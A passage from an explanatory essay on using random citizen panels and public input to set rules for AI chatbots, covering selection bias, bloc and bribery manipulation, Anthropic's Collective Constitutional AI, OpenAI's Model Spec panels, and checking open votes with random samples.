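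Their own method estimates each volunteer's probability of accepting, q, and gives that volunteer a chance of selection proportional to 1/q. Suppose an organiser invites 30,000 graduates, of whom 6% accept, and 30,000 non-graduates, of whom 2% accept. The 100 panel members are then chosen from 1,800 graduates and 600 non-graduates. Each non-graduate volunteer has three times the chance of each graduate volunteer, so each group gets 50 seats on average. Everyone invited therefore started with the same 1 in 600 chance of reaching the panel.

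Estimating q is difficult because people who ignore the letter provide no information about themselves. The researchers compared the Climate Assembly volunteers with 1,915 people from a general survey to find which traits were more common among the volunteers. In simulations that took these estimates as correct, the method gave everyone close to an equal chance of selection and kept each group's seats near its share of the population.

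Correcting for recorded traits does little against a bloc whose members look like everyone else. If their traits suggest a 5% chance of accepting an invitation but they always accept, each member is about 17 times as likely to get a seat as they would be if everyone had an equal chance. Flanigan and colleagues point out that underestimating someone's willingness to serve only raises that person's chance of a seat. They offer this as reassurance that keen volunteers are treated fairly, but the same effect gives a bloc an advantage.

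Quotas limit a bloc whose members share a recorded trait. If they all lived in a region with 8% of the population, a regional quota would hold them to about 8% of the seats. An organiser could also set quotas for opinions on the question itself, but a volunteer can lie about an opinion more easily than about an address.

### Lying to get a seat

Climate Assembly UK shows how lying can improve a volunteer's chance of selection. An ordinary volunteer had about a 6% chance of a seat, and only four volunteers were unconcerned about climate change. If the organiser had reserved six seats for unconcerned people, two other volunteers could have guaranteed themselves seats by falsely claiming to be unconcerned.

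*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) examines how to select people from a pool of volunteers who may misreport their traits. A method called Leximin seems fair because it makes the lowest chance of selection among volunteers as high as possible, but a volunteer can push their own chance up to 100% by lying. Another method, Minimax, limits this gain by keeping the highest chance as low as possible.

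*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) also measures how far a group of liars can reduce an honest volunteer's chance of selection, and how many seats the liars can shift to a group they favour. It criticises an earlier defence that minimised the largest departure from an equal chance. That defence typically leaves many volunteers with no chance, because when one volunteer with rare traits must have a very high chance, reducing many others to zero does not increase the largest departure.

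People who drop out after selection can unbalance a panel again. *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to choose replacements.

### A constitution written by 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, asked a sample of Americans to write rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the country's mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data.

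Participants used a website called Polis to vote on short statements, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also rejected demands that this kind of training could not meet, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

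The software divided participants into two groups by their voting patterns, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement supported by 95% of one group and 40% of the other would fail with a score of 0.38, while one supported by 86% of both would pass with 0.74. As on Community Notes, this makes it hard for a one-sided bloc to add a rule but easier to block one. If 95% of one group support a statement, just under a quarter of the other can keep it out by not agreeing.

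The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, producing a list of 75 principles that Anthropic (2023) called a constitution. About half of the ideas overlapped with the company's own constitution for its chatbot Claude. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and access for people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained two test models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including disability, and did about as well as the other model in mathematics and general knowledge. It matched the opinions of every American political group slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Huang, Liao and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

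The experiment showed that a company can train a model on rules from a public sample, but it did not give the public lasting control. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution written by a small internal team with advice from outside experts and the model. Landemore points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that ordinary users had no part in it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* also criticises the document for placing Anthropic above everyone else who might instruct the model.

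### OpenAI's panel and its successors

In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank chatbot answers, but it kept more of the decision for itself. Participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI also had an AI model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, and participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

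Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt, and were less willing to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules. The company did not check the final proposals with the participants. It argued that people judging one answer at a time might not consider wider dangers, such as large-scale political manipulation. That is a reasonable objection to counting their rankings as votes, but a panel could have heard the argument before deciding.

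Participants in the same study also gave their reasons by rating criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and writing their own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained, covering 986 prompts. OpenAI released the criteria as a research tool and said they did not represent its views. In a later test with 982 people, participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria just over 60% of the time.

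Even within a sample, the scoring method can give one person a large influence. In the fuller version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant wrote a criterion, only that participant rated it. If they gave it 10, it would count as much as a criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated criteria per prompt, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the pool.

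Other recent exercises have been advisory. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents in a forum that Stanford University ran with six companies, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans from an online panel run by the polling company YouGov, with quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. The survey included people who do not use AI, but it did not give respondents a vote on any rule.

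When OpenAI revised its Model Spec again in October 2026, it still said that it writes the document and sets the limits within which developers and users can direct its models (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

Local government has come closer to an ordinary citizens' assembly. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how the county should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

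Several of the company exercises used participants who had joined a survey panel, so the participants were not a random sample of the public. Members of a bloc could not easily choose to receive a particular survey, but they could join the panel in advance. Paid panels also attract some fake respondents.

### Objections to small panels

A small panel can miss people who suffer a rare harm. If a chatbot endangers one user in 1,000, a random panel of 100 has a 90% chance of including none of them. The panel would need about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of including at least one. Organisers can add affected people as witnesses without giving them extra votes, but the organisers need to know about the harm first.

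*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are best at judging what society values and how much risk it should accept, which does not usually require diagnosing a technical failure. On that view, a company should keep an open channel for complaints and let an assembly decide how seriously to treat the reported harms.

Bribery is cheaper when there are fewer people to bribe. On a panel of 100 that opposes a proposal by 60 to 40, changing 11 votes is enough to pass it. In an open vote that opponents lead by 30,000 to 20,000, it takes 5,001. To make bribery harder, the organiser can keep the members' names secret, use a secret ballot so that nobody can prove how they voted, and draw a new panel for each question. These precautions work better for an online survey than for an assembly that meets in public over several months.

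A company that runs the panel itself may not need to bribe anyone. OpenAI chose the prompts for its participants, and Anthropic's researchers decided which statements to remove. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) therefore proposes a global assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Someone would still have to choose its witnesses and pay for it, so the organiser would still have influence.

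People who were not selected may also refuse to accept the result. With a panel of 100 in an electorate of a million, 999,900 people have no vote. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy should focus less on temporary panels and more on the lasting publics through which citizens influence decisions. Supporters of sortition can reply that at 5% turnout, 950,000 people don't vote either, and that the draw gives everyone the same chance of being selected. But those 950,000 people could have voted, unlike the people who weren't drawn for the panel.

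Whether people accept a panel may depend on who is on it. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) surveyed people in Britain, asking which of two imaginary members would represent them better. The members varied in age, education, region, party, concern about climate change and other traits. An organiser can use such answers to set quotas on the traits that matter to the public.

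Another possible reply is to use AI representatives, which could speak for many more people than a panel can hold. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents discussed AI policy on behalf of 746 people. Participants thought the process was useful and fair, though most would rather have taken part themselves. In separate tests, agents had more influence when they were instructed to be wordier or less cooperative. A bloc could exploit this by giving all its members' agents the same aggressive instructions, so equal numbers of agents would not guarantee equal influence.

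### Using a sample to check an open vote

An organiser can use a random panel to check an open vote rather than rely on the panel alone. The vote lets anyone raise a problem, including people with rare complaints, and the panel tests whether the result reflects the wider public. Landemore proposes a large-scale version that begins with an online consultation through the big chatbots. Citizens' assemblies would then confirm, amend or replace the resulting draft, with referendums where possible.

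Suppose 11,000 fake accounts help a proposal pass by 31,000 votes to 30,000, although 60% of the public oppose it. The organiser then puts the same question to 1,000 people drawn at random from a population register, which excludes the fake accounts. If they all answer, about 600 will oppose the proposal, and the chance that a majority support it is less than one in a billion.

The check is much weaker against the bloc of 10,000 real people. If the organiser invites 20,000 people, about 200 of them belong to the bloc. If all 200 accept but only 5% of the others do, the sample supports the proposal by 596 to 594 and confirms a result that most people oppose. If 50% of the others accepted, 2,000 invitations would bring in just as many of them but only about 20 bloc members, and the sample would oppose the proposal by 594 to 416. The organiser therefore gains more by spending money on persuading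 reluctant people to answer than on sending more invitations.

The organiser must also decide in advance what happens if the vote and the sample disagree. If both must approve a change, a bloc has to win both to pass it but can still block it by winning either one. Alternatively, the organiser can publish the disagreement and hold the vote again. This warns opponents who did not vote, which a hidden bloc tries to prevent, but it also delays legitimate changes when the sample is wrong by chance.

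AI companies could check ratings in the same way, by asking randomly chosen users to rate an answer and comparing their ratings with those that volunteers submit. X already shows some Community Notes to users at random. An AI company should select accounts rather than conversations, because otherwise a bloc could improve its chances of being chosen by asking about the same subject repeatedly. The company would still need to check identities to keep out fake accounts.

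Random selection, like compulsion, cannot supply raters for a subject few people ask about. If 40 people ask about Finnish inheritance law each month and 5% agree to rate the answers, the company will get ratings from two people. It would do better to draw several lawyers at random from a Finnish professional register and pay them to check the answers.
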